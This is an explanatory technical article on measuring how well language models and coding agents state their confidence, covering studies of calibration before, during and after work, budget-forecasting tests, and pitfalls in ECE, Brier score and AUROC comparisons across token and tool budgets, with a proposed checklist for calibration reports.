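CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem 32 times. The reward for the first statement depends on its squared distance from the share of those attempts that are right, while the reward for the second depends on whether that particular attempt is right. Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems and compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods in which the model states its confidence only once.

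On 1,000 other mathematics problems, CALIBER gave the 7-billion-parameter model an ECE of 0.028, 52.5% lower than the 0.059 of the best single-confidence method. Its Brier score and AUROC were also the best. For the larger model, CALIBER's ECE was only slightly lower than that of the next-best method on that measure (0.022 against 0.023), but the other method had an AUROC of 0.508, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. These figures are probably slightly too favorable, because the team used the same 1,000 problems to choose which training checkpoint to report for each method.

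The models had trained only on mathematics, so science and factual questions were a harder test. The table compares CALIBER's ECE with that of the best single-confidence method on each set.

| Questions | 7B, best single | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, best single | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.121 | 0.082 | 0.119 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.464 | 0.296 | 0.374 | 0.399 |

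CALIBER had the lower ECE in five of the six comparisons. Its AUROC on these sets equalled the best rival's once and was otherwise slightly lower, so it didn't improve discrimination. On SimpleQA, both models were right only about 5% of the time and remained very overconfident.

These scores all use confidence stated after the work. Finlay and colleagues report average forecasts separately for right and wrong answers, and weighting those averages by the shares of right and wrong answers gives an overall average for each set.

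| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 78.0% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| | 30B | 81.7% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| GPQA | 7B | 38.2% | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| | 30B | 58.0% | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 63.0% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| | 30B | 57.0% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5.0% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| | 30B | 4.9% | 0.88 | 0.45 |

The smaller model's forecasts were close to its accuracy on mathematics and trivia. The larger model forecast about 0.9 on everything, including questions it almost never got right. Its confidence on SimpleQA fell by an average of 0.43 after it had done the work, and a good forecaster would have allowed for that drop at the start. CALIBER therefore taught the larger model to judge its finished answers fairly well, but not to forecast its accuracy before starting.

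The training schedule may explain this. All 32 attempts share one target for the forecast, so its reward varies little between them, and the other rewards tend to outweigh it. The team found that forecasts collapsed to a handful of values when all the rewards were active from the start, so they trained the forecast alone first. This stage took 400 of the 500 training steps for the smaller model but only 100 for the larger one, whose forecasts may have collapsed again during the remaining 400.

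The team also swapped the targets to test whether the choice matters. This raised the ECE of the later confidence on all three unfamiliar sets for both models, for instance from 0.025 to 0.143 for the larger model on GPQA. On mathematics, the smaller model did slightly better with the targets swapped. The increase on the unfamiliar sets fits the algebra above, since a success rate is the wrong target for a finished answer. But the comparison doesn't test the forecasts, so it's unclear whether they would do as well with single outcomes as targets instead of the success rate.

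### Coding agents before and after the work

A model's confidence should be more accurate after the work, because the model then has its answer as well as the question. This mostly holds on short questions. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models on factual, logical and mathematical questions. Confidence after answering was generally better calibrated and discriminated better between correct and incorrect answers, with the largest gains in mathematics. On logic, however, the two commercial models discriminated better before answering.

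The stated forecasts also left out information that the models had. Kale trained simple classifiers on the open models' internal activations, recorded before the models answered. The best classifiers had an ECE about 0.2 lower than the stated forecasts on facts and logic, but only 0.01 lower on mathematics, where getting the right answer probably depends heavily on how the working turns out.

On long programming tasks, seeing the finished work seems to help much less. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which consists of repairs and additions to real software. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it could read the code but not run it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, again without running tests. In a second version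 of the review, the prompt told it to search for bugs before giving its estimate. The gaps below are mean confidence minus success rate.

| Model | Success rate | Gap before | Gap after | Gap after bug search | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +0.35 | +0.39 | +0.26 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +0.77 | +0.55 | +0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
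| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +0.37 | +0.34 | +0.20 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of its success averaged 73% after the work, but its actual success rate was 35%. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%. For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews afterward, but the differences are not significant. GPT-5.2-Codex's 95% interval for AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

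Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. The forecast was 45%, because the work depended on the exact name of a setting that the agent couldn't look up. The reviewer saw code that looked sound and gave 82%, but the change failed. The reviewer had only the finished change, without the record of how the agent arrived at it. An agent that judges its own work and can run tests has more information, so these results may understate how accurate confidence can be when it is asked for after the work.

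The bug-finding prompt lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But when a reviewer is far too confident, lowering every estimate by the same amount improves calibration even if the reviewer has found no real bugs. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by nearly the same amount on failed changes (0.12) as on successful ones (0.11). Claude's fell more on failed changes (0.16 against 0.08), as did Gemini's (0.18 against 0.05). A larger fall on failures would be a real improvement in judgement, but with so few tasks neither difference is significant. The bug search also used almost twice as many steps as the ordinary review and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, so any real gain may come partly from the larger budget.

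None of these estimates was good enough to beat a constant. Stating 35% for every task would have given GPT-5.2-Codex a Brier score of about 0.23, while the best of the tested methods scored 0.31. The same is true of the other two models and their own success rates. (A user wouldn't know the success rate in advance, of course, but could estimate it from a few dozen earlier tasks.)

### Confidence during the work

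Halfway through a task, there may be no answer to judge yet, so *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence at each step as the probability that the whole run will succeed, given everything so far. The correctness of the current step would be a poor target because many different steps can lead to a solution. Under this definition, the confidence at every step of a run is scored against the same outcome, so a score that pools all steps gives long runs more weight than short ones.

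On a fixed set of tasks, the average of calibrated estimates should equal the success rate at every stage, with new information raising some estimates and lowering others. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, the average fell for all three models, and confidence declined on 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's. Between the one-quarter and three-quarter points of the runs, Claude's average fell from 0.58 to 0.17, below its success rate of 0.27, and GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 0.67 to 0.47. The estimates fell by about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so the decline gave almost no information about which runs would succeed.

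In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models software tasks with a budget of 70 tool calls. After every call, they asked the model how likely it was to succeed before the calls ran out. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on the others, so their AUROC improved early in the run, but it later fell below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models got better at discrimination as they worked.

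The two studies used different models and tasks, but who gave the estimate may matter more. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to review the run and prompted it to consider signs of confusion. That prompt may have produced some of the doubt.

### Whether the task fits the remaining budget

An agent that is likely to run out of tokens should report this while there is still time to stop or ask for more. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could do this in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software repair and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run without a cap, then replayed it to the same model turn by turn. At each turn, the model saw a cap and how much of it had been used, and had to either give a range for what it still needed or declare the task impossible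 within the cap.

In all 20 pairings of model and setting, the ranges were more often too low than too high. On runs that failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings came in the last fifth of the run, too late to save much of the budget. On the search questions, three of the five models never correctly identified a run that would fail, but these runs averaged only two to four turns, so the models had few chances to do so.

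The models that solved the most tasks were not reliably the best at forecasting. In software repair, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks (71.9%), but its predicted range contained the true remaining need in only 30.3% of the cases scored. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8%, and its ranges contained the true need 44.3% of the time. Part of the difference is that GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges were wider, and Opus did better on a score that penalises width.

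The warnings were still useful. Stopping runs at the first "impossible" would have cut the tokens used on failed runs by 28% to 64%, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training improved the yes-or-no judgement more than the ranges. On the puzzle, fine-tuning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether a run was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. After further training, 47% of its ranges contained the true need, up from 10.5% originally. The 90% may be less impressive than it looks, because the weakest model in the main test solved only 7% of its puzzles, and always answering "impossible" on runs like those would be right 93% of the time.

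*TokenCast* (2026) trains a separate forecaster to predict an agent's total token use and update the prediction as the run proceeds. In replays of 288 software runs by GPT-5.4, stopping limits based on these forecasts reduced token use by 21.3% compared with fixed limits, and the same number of runs reached their recorded end. The replays didn't measure whether the agent had solved the task.

### Forecasts scored under the wrong budget

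As the digits of pi showed, a forecast made for one budget and scored under another can look badly calibrated through no fault of the forecaster. To measure the effect, let s(B) be the success rate under budget B. If a model forecasts p for budget B₁ and the tester runs it under B₂, the measured gap is

p − s(B₂) = [p − s(B₁)] + [s(B₁) − s(B₂)]

The first bracket is the forecaster's error, and the second is the effect of changing the budget. In the rodeo example, suppose 18% is exactly right without the article and 78% is exactly right with it. A tester who asks for the forecast before supplying the article will record 60 points of underconfidence.

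Changing only the reasoning effort has the same effect on a smaller scale. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B solved 86.6% of mathematics problems at low effort and 92.0% at high effort, taking the most common of five answers. Forecasts perfectly calibrated at low effort would therefore look underconfident by 5.4 points if the model were run at high effort, and the reverse mismatch would make forecasts look overconfident by the same amount.

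Success was also harder to predict at high effort. A simple classifier using the model's activations from before it began to answer had an AUROC of 0.78 at low effort and 0.64 at high effort, although a more flexible classifier reached 0.76 at high effort. So even when the forecast and the test use the same budget, AUROC may be lower at a higher budget because the remaining failures are harder to predict, not because the model is worse at judging its own ability.

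Subtracting the average difference between the budgets won't correct a mismatched score, because a bigger budget helps some questions more than others. Suppose a model without tools has a 20% chance of getting a long multiplication right and a 50% chance of getting an obscure date right. With a code interpreter, its chance on the multiplication rises to 99%, while its chance on the date stays at 50%. The forecasts made without tools then rank the two questions in the wrong order, so the mismatch damages discrimination as well as calibration.

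Prompts often don't specify the compute or tool budget. *Beyond Calibration* asks the model how likely it is to solve the problem and tells it not to solve it yet, but doesn't say how much reasoning will follow or whether tools will be available. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) instead asks for the chance of a right answer in a single direct attempt, with no tools, self-correction or collaboration.

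The forecast needs a budget limit too. A reasoning model can solve a short problem in its hidden reasoning and then report its confidence in the finished answer as a "forecast". Barkan and colleagues prevented this on short programming tasks by setting the reasoning budget to zero. Replies to the prompt that rules out tools were capped at 256 tokens, which leaves little room to work out a hard problem first.

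Lin and colleagues may have introduced a mismatch. The recorded agent worked without a limit, but the model judging its progress knew the cap. When that model called a task feasible, it may have meant that it could finish within the cap by working more efficiently from then on, which could be true even though the recorded run went over. This would explain some of the optimism in their results. Telling the agent about the cap from the start and enforcing it during the run would show how much.

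## Comparing calibration scores across budgets

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer, and is right 50% of the time without tools and 85% of the time with them. With tools, its expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.40 to 0.05, but its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

| Setting | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for a constant equal to accuracy | AUROC |
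|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 50% | 0.40 | 0.410 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| With tools | 85% | 0.05 | 0.130 | 0.128 | 0.5 |

The improvement is real for someone using the model, because "90%" is now close to the model's actual accuracy. But it isn't evidence of better self-knowledge, because AUROC stays at chance and, even with tools, the Brier score is no better than that of a constant forecast.

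### How accuracy changes ECE

If a model always states the same confidence q and has accuracy a, then

ECE = |a − q|

Brier = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If a model assigns the same confidence, q = 0.9, to every answer, ECE falls as accuracy increases to 90% and then rises, so accuracies of 85% and 95% give the same ECE. The Brier score continues to fall as accuracy increases past 90%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend this to models whose confidence varies. Suppose mean confidence is μ₁ on right answers and μ₀ on wrong ones, and both stay the same when accuracy changes. As long as the model is overconfident in every bin,

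ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

With μ₁ = 0.9 and μ₀ = 0.8, each 10-point gain in accuracy lowers the ECE by 0.09. Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in eight pairs of open models on five question sets. In five of the pairs, both members were the same model, run with thinking on and off or at high and low effort. The larger one member's lead in accuracy, the further its ECE tended to fall below the other's (the correlation was −0.67).

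Three proposed corrections remove the accuracy difference between two models. The first keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. The third has both models rate the same pool of candidate answers. The model with the lower raw ECE still had the lower ECE under all three corrections in only 28% of 120 comparisons.

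That figure probably overstates the problem, because reweighting can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model states 0.9 for half its answers and 0.7 for the other half, and is right 90% and 70% of the time. Its accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero. Reweighting the answers to bring accuracy down to 50% means counting each wrong answer four times as much as each right one. Accuracy then drops to 69% in the first group and 37% in the second, and ECE rises to 0.28. The reweighting assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers should stay the same when accuracy changes, but a calibrated model would lower both on a harder test. Keeping only questions with matching outcomes has a similar flaw, because it selects answers by whether they were right.

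To compare budgets, a tester could pool the closed-book and with-search answers to each question and ask the model for its confidence in both under each budget. The claims are then fixed, so their truth doesn't depend on the budget. However, this measures how well the model judges answers it is shown, and a model may favour its own answers.

### Scale's study of o3

*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) shows how a model can get a much lower calibration error without much better judgement. Scale, a company that supplies training data and tests AI models, had found that OpenAI's o3 had a far lower calibration error than earlier models on the very hard academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Han, Lee and colleagues compared each model's error with the error it would have had if its confidences were random numbers between 0 and 100.

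| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

The older models did much worse than random, and o3 was not significantly better than random. Its confidences were spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, and a plot of accuracy against confidence showed no clear relationship. On a test where every model is usually wrong, a model can reduce its error just by stating lower confidences.

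The team then tried GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that all four models almost always solve. On these problems, o1 stated 100% confidence nearly every time and had an error of only 4%. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of this case, in which uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low ECE because accuracy is high. By contrast, o3 was right 96.7% of the time but stated 84% confidence on average, and its error was 24%.

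A small change to the prompt, asking for an explanation of the confidence score as well as the answer, reduced that 24% to 9%. Although o3 never gave the explanation, it stopped stating confidences below 50%, and its accuracy hardly changed. A tester who had added a calculator at the same time might have attributed the drop to the calculator.

OpenAI has since replaced these models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. However, *ConfidenceBench*, which used Brier scores to evaluate later models, found that newer models were not always better calibrated.

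### Answers that drop out of the score

A comparison can also go wrong because the two scores cover different answers. Some runs hit the token cap, some end in a refusal, and some contain no usable confidence. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), accuracy covers all responses but the confidence measures cover only those with a valid confidence, so subtracting that accuracy from the mean confidence would mix two groups of answers. The share of valid responses can also change with the budget. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that their longer responses may have been more likely to contain a readable number. If so, their budgets were scored on different questions.

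Token caps create a particularly misleading sample. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, show three attempts by Qwen3-8B to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens, another gave a wrong answer after 3,032, and the last was still testing primes when it hit the cap at 4,096. This is how the same three attempts would score under different caps:

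| Cap (tokens) | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy of finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Raising the cap halves the accuracy of finished attempts, from 100% to 50%, without making any attempt worse. If the model stated 90% confidence whenever it finished, it would look underconfident by 10 points under the lower cap and overconfident by 40 points under the higher one.

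Jiang and colleagues treat "unfinished" as a separate outcome, so the shares of right, wrong and unfinished answers add up to 100% at every budget. In their data on ten model configurations and 2,787 mathematics problems, the weaker models' failures were mostly wrong answers, while the stronger models more often ran out of tokens. Dropping unfinished runs would therefore remove a larger share of the stronger models' failures.

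Counting every unfinished run as wrong creates a different problem, because the score then partly measures whether the model finished. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a test of how models read diagrams, compared caps of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. Excluding runs that hit the cap typically shrank the estimated effect of the budget to about two thirds of its original size. The smaller estimate may itself be biased, because the runs that finish are a selected sample.

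The same token limit, even a generous one, can affect models and question sets differently. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that a limit of 32,768 tokens cut off under 1% of runs on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On the harder AIME problems, it cut off 7% to 11% of runs for reasoning models and 0.3% to 7% for the others. Testers sometimes respond by changing the budget for the affected models. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) turned reasoning off for Kimi K2.6 and set it to low for GLM 5.3 after both had used up their tokens on reasoning and returned many empty replies. This recovered the answers, but the two models then ran at different reasoning settings.

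"The Confidence Dichotomy" measured confidence on wrong answers by scoring only the questions that a model fails in every setting. This is even worse, because a calibrated model can look more overconfident on those questions with a bigger budget.

### Bins, formulas and small samples

Two scores can both be called "calibration error" and come from different formulas. The Scale study used the root-mean-square (RMS) version, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

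RMS error = √( Σₘ (nₘ / n) × (accₘ − confₘ)² )

Squaring gives more weight to large gaps. If 90% of answers have no gap and the other 10% have a gap of 0.5, ECE is 0.05 but the RMS error is 0.16. With the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than ECE.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than the overall overconfidence gap, yet all four models in the Scale table have reported errors slightly below their gaps. For o1, the gap is 85 points and the reported error is 83. Leaving one bin in 25 out of the sum would be enough to produce that difference. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding about o3, but it is another reason not to compare these percentages with ECEs reported elsewhere.

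Papers also bin answers differently. ECE usually uses bins of equal width, such as 0.8 to 0.9. *AssertBench* (2025) sorts answers by confidence and puts 50 in each bin, and *HLE-Verified* (2026), which scores models on corrected questions from Humanity's Last Exam, uses a bin size of 100. When hundreds of answers share a confidence of 95%, bins that hold a fixed number of answers split them arbitrarily.

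The number of bins also affects calibration scores. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's ECE on a multiple-choice exam differed by up to about 13% (relative) between 10 and 20 bins, because most of its confidences were 90, 95 or 100. According to *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), changing only the number of bins can reverse which of two predictors looks better calibrated.

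Small samples inflate ECE because chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy, and ECE averages their absolute values. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly over ten bins will have a measured ECE of about 0.10 on average with 100 answers and about 0.03 with 1,000. This can easily bias a comparison of budgets, since runs with search or long reasoning are expensive and testers may use fewer questions for them. If the expensive setting was run on 100 questions, scoring the cheaper one on the same 100 removes the difference in sample size.

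AUROC needs enough wrong answers and is undefined if there are none. With 98 right answers and 2 wrong ones, there are 196 pairs, but the result depends almost entirely on the model's confidence in the two wrong answers. Testers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws samples of the same size from the answers, with replacement, and recalculates the score for each. Here, about 13% of the samples would contain no wrong answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) discards such samples, which is unavoidable, but if there are many of them, the interval describes only the cases in which AUROC was defined.

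### How wording changes the effect of tools

Whether a model uses a tool it has been given can depend on how the tester words the instructions. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six open models on questions about molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics, with five wordings of each instruction. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to count the heavy atoms in a molecule. It called the tool under four of the wordings and was right every time. Under the fifth, it counted in prose instead and got the answer wrong.

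To measure stability, they took the difference in accuracy between two models, D(w), under each wording w:

wording spread = max D(w) − min D(w)

With six models there are 15 pairs, and four ways of writing each molecule make 60 comparisons. The spread was wider with tools than with reasoning alone in 37 of them and narrower in 2. Some rankings reversed, with one model ahead by more than 5 points under one wording and behind by more than 5 under another. With tools, this happened to 4 of the 15 pairs on molecules, 4 on music and 2 on mathematics. It never happened with reasoning alone. (They treat the counts of wider and narrower spreads as exploratory, because they haven't shown that their significance tests keep to the intended error rate when accuracy differs between the two conditions.)

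On molecules, the cause was mainly how often each model called the tool. If c is the share of runs with a call, and a₁ and a₀ are the accuracies with and without one, then

accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀)

When models called the tool, they were right at least 97% of the time, so accuracy closely followed c. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski printed the tool's result in the prompt, so that no call was necessary, the median spread fell from 0.17 to 0.02. Three of the models called the tool every time once they could use their built-in tool-call format, and the widening disappeared. On tables and mathematics, where the tools returned only intermediate results, call frequency explained little of the variation.

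The study measured accuracy, but calibration would change with it. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence, and is right 98% of the time when it calls a tool and 45% of the time when it doesn't. If one wording leads it to call the tool every time, it is underconfident by 8 points. If another leads it to call the tool half the time, its accuracy is 71.5% and it is overconfident by 18.5 points. A tester should therefore run both settings under several wordings and compare both call frequencies and scores.

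How a model is asked for its confidence matters at least as much. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked small Qwen models for a number, for a verbal label, and for a choice between answering and passing. The three measures were at most weakly correlated, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25. A wrong answer lost 2 points and a right one earned 1, so passing makes sense only below 67% confidence. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90% or more. Changing the format of the request between budgets could easily hide the effect of the budget.

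### Pairing the same questions

The best protection against most of these problems is to use the same questions, the same confidence prompt and the same rule for unfinished runs in both settings. Ghosh and colleagues show how much the choice of questions can change a result. They compared three sources of confidence, each on whichever questions it was available for, and ECE was nearly identical, between 0.036 and 0.043. They then kept only the 842 questions that had all three.

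| Source of confidence | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Brier score | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.171 | 0.032 |
| Classifier on internal activations | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.152 | 0.052 |
| Agreement among 10 samples | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.064 |

Of the three methods, stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. After adjustment on separate questions, it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%, so its calibration error was low but it separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Ranking the methods by ECE alone would therefore mislead anyone who needs to know which answers to trust.

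In an invented comparison of two budgets, one model answers the same 1,000 questions closed-book and then with search, giving each answer a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.6.

| | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 0.9 (right) | 500 (350) | 800 (680) |
| Answers at 0.6 (right) | 500 (150) | 200 (120) |
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Mean confidence | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| ECE | 0.25 | 0.04 |
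| Brier score | 0.275 | 0.152 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.625 |

ECE improves greatly because accuracy rises by 30 points and confidence by only 9. But AUROC gets worse because search mainly corrected low-confidence mistakes. It reduced wrong answers at 0.6 confidence from 350 to 80, but those at 0.9 only from 150 to 120. Users see fewer confident mistakes, but low confidence is now a weaker sign that an answer is wrong.

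Pairing also makes the estimates more precise. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, 320 answers go from wrong to right and 20 go from right to wrong. Accuracy then rises by 30 points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.1 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the interval would be plus or minus 4.0 points. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, compares accuracy with McNemar's test, which depends only on the answers that switched. For Brier score, ECE and AUROC, it uses a paired bootstrap, which draws questions at random and recalculates both scores on the same draw. If each question has several runs, the tester should draw whole questions with all their runs, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) does, because runs on the same question are not independent.

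*Pinocchio* (2026) compares the AUROCs of different methods with DeLong's test, a standard test for two AUROCs measured on the same examples. The usual form of the test assumes that both methods rank the same right and wrong answers. Search changes which answers are right, so a bootstrap over questions is safer. In the invented example, even an interval that ignores the pairing puts the fall in AUROC between about 0.03 and 0.12, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

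### Baselines and recalibration

Random confidences, as in the Scale study, are a weak baseline. Their expected Brier score is 1/3 at any accuracy, while a constant confidence equal to the accuracy a scores a(1 − a), which is at most 0.25. In the invented example, the constant scores 0.250 closed-book and 0.160 with search. The model's own confidences score 0.275 closed-book, which is worse than the constant, and 0.152 with search, which is slightly better. This seems to suggest that search improved the model's judgement.

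Recalibration tests that suggestion. The tester uses one set of questions to measure how often answers at each stated confidence are right, then replaces the stated confidences on another set with those frequencies. The two sets must be separate, because fitting and scoring on the same answers would automatically bring ECE to zero here. If the frequencies are the same in both sets, closed-book confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.7 and 0.3, and with search they become 0.85 and 0.6.

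| | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, constant equal to accuracy | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Brier score, recalibrated | 0.210 | 0.150 |
| Improvement over the constant | 0.040 | 0.010 |

After recalibration removes the overconfidence, the model's confidence is more informative closed-book. The raw closed-book score was poor because confidence was too high throughout. AUROC, which this recalibration does not change, was already higher closed-book.

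The same check works when accuracy doesn't change, for example after a new prompt. If two prompts have different ECEs but the same Brier score after recalibration, the new prompt only shifted the confidence scores. If the recalibrated Brier score also improves, the model has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Each budget needs its own recalibration. Applying the closed-book correction to answers produced with search would lower confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 and from 0.6 to 0.3, and raise ECE from 0.04 to 0.18. A company that recalibrates an assistant before giving it a search tool should expect to recalibrate it again afterwards.

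### Comparisons that remain invalid

No correction can make a closed-book ECE comparable with a with-search ECE measured on different questions. For example, a small reasoning model had an ECE of 0.702 on SimpleQA without search, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an ECE of 0.177 on Korean browsing questions with search. The difference of 0.525 combines the effects of the model, the questions, the prompt and the search tool, which can't be separated using these two scores alone. Even if both tests used the same model, the questions could account for the whole difference.

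An RMS error can't be compared with an ECE, and a score on finished runs can't be compared with one that counts unfinished runs as wrong. A tester who has kept every answer, confidence and outcome can easily recalculate both scores in the same way, but published averages alone aren't enough to do this. A change in calibration also can't be credited to a tool when one setting used stated confidence and the other used agreement among samples, because the source of the confidence changed along with the budget.

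## What a calibration report should state

Readers can spot an invalid comparison only if testers publish the settings behind each score. A report should give both the token and tool-call limits and how much of each the model used, because a model may use far less than it is allowed.

| Setting | Why it matters | What to state |
|---|---|---|
| Model and question set | Providers update models, and testers correct or replace questions | The exact version of each, and the dates of the test |
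| Effort | Default levels differ between models | The level requested, or the name of the default |
| Tokens | A low cap cuts off long reasoning | The cap, which tokens it counts, the median number used and the share of runs that hit the cap |
| Enforcement | A model that knows its limit can finish in time | Whether software stops the run at the cap, and whether the prompt mentions the cap |
| Code | A program with internet access can also search | Language, libraries, time limit per program and internet access |
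| Search | Live results change and may contain the test's answers | Search engine or document collection, date, results per query and blocked sites |
| Tool calls | Models use the same limit very differently | The limit for each tool, and average calls for right and for wrong answers |
| Samples | Extra samples use compute and can change both the answer and the confidence | Samples per question, and how they produce the answer and the confidence |
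| Confidence request | Timing and wording both affect the number | The full prompt, and whether it comes before, during or after the work |
| Missing results | Refusals and unfinished runs can distort the score | The number of each, and how the score treats them |

The report should also state where its token counts come from. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses the counts that each provider's API returns, which include reasoning tokens even when the API hides their text. If a provider returns no count, the company counts the tokens in the response text, which would miss any hidden reasoning.

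Even a few missing results can swamp a calibration score. The grading prompt for *Humanity's Last Exam* tells the judge to enter 100 when a response contains no confidence. Taken literally, this turns a plain refusal into a wrong answer with 100% confidence. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the questions and is perfectly calibrated on the rest. If the refusals fall into bins of their own, the ECE is 0.10, and the RMS error that this test uses is

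√(0.1 × 1²) ≈ 0.32

Leaving out the refusals would make both scores zero. Readers need to know the rule and the number of refusals to tell these cases apart.

### What current tests disclose

Scale's official leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* describes its grading well. It names the judge model, gives confidence intervals for accuracy and sets the temperature (the randomness of the output) to zero where possible. It gives much less detail about budgets. Artificial Analysis runs a refined 1,000-question version of the test called HLE-Diamond and publishes long notes on its methods. The table compares these two with the set-up and results that Lee and colleagues describe for their Korean browsing test.

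| | *Humanity's Last Exam* | Lee and colleagues | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | In some model names | Not given | In some model names |
| Token cap | Not given | Not given | 16,384, or the developer's maximum for reasoning models |
| Tools | Not given | Perplexity Search, up to 10 calls | None |
| Actual use | Not given | Average calls for right and wrong answers | Cost of the full set of tests |
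| Confidence prompt | Given | Not given | The official prompt |
| Calibration score | RMS error | ECE with five bins | None |

Two models on the official leaderboard have almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. That gap could be a real difference in self-knowledge, or it could come partly from reasoning effort, runs that hit a cap, or missing confidences. The leaderboard doesn't include enough information for a reader to tell. Two of its 55 entries have no calibration error, although it is described there as an important metric.

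The choice of questions also depends on a tool budget. In April 2025 the organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. Search will therefore probably help less on this test than on ordinary questions. A report should state whether the organisers used a tool to select the questions.

Lee and colleagues disclose the search budget much more fully, but their description of the calibration score omits the confidence assigned to refusals. GPT-5.5 gave no answer to 10 of 60 sampled questions, and these count as failures for accuracy. If refusals were equally common in the main test and counted as wrong with 100% confidence, they would contribute about 0.17 to GPT-5.5's ECE of 0.319, but almost nothing if the model gave them a confidence near zero.

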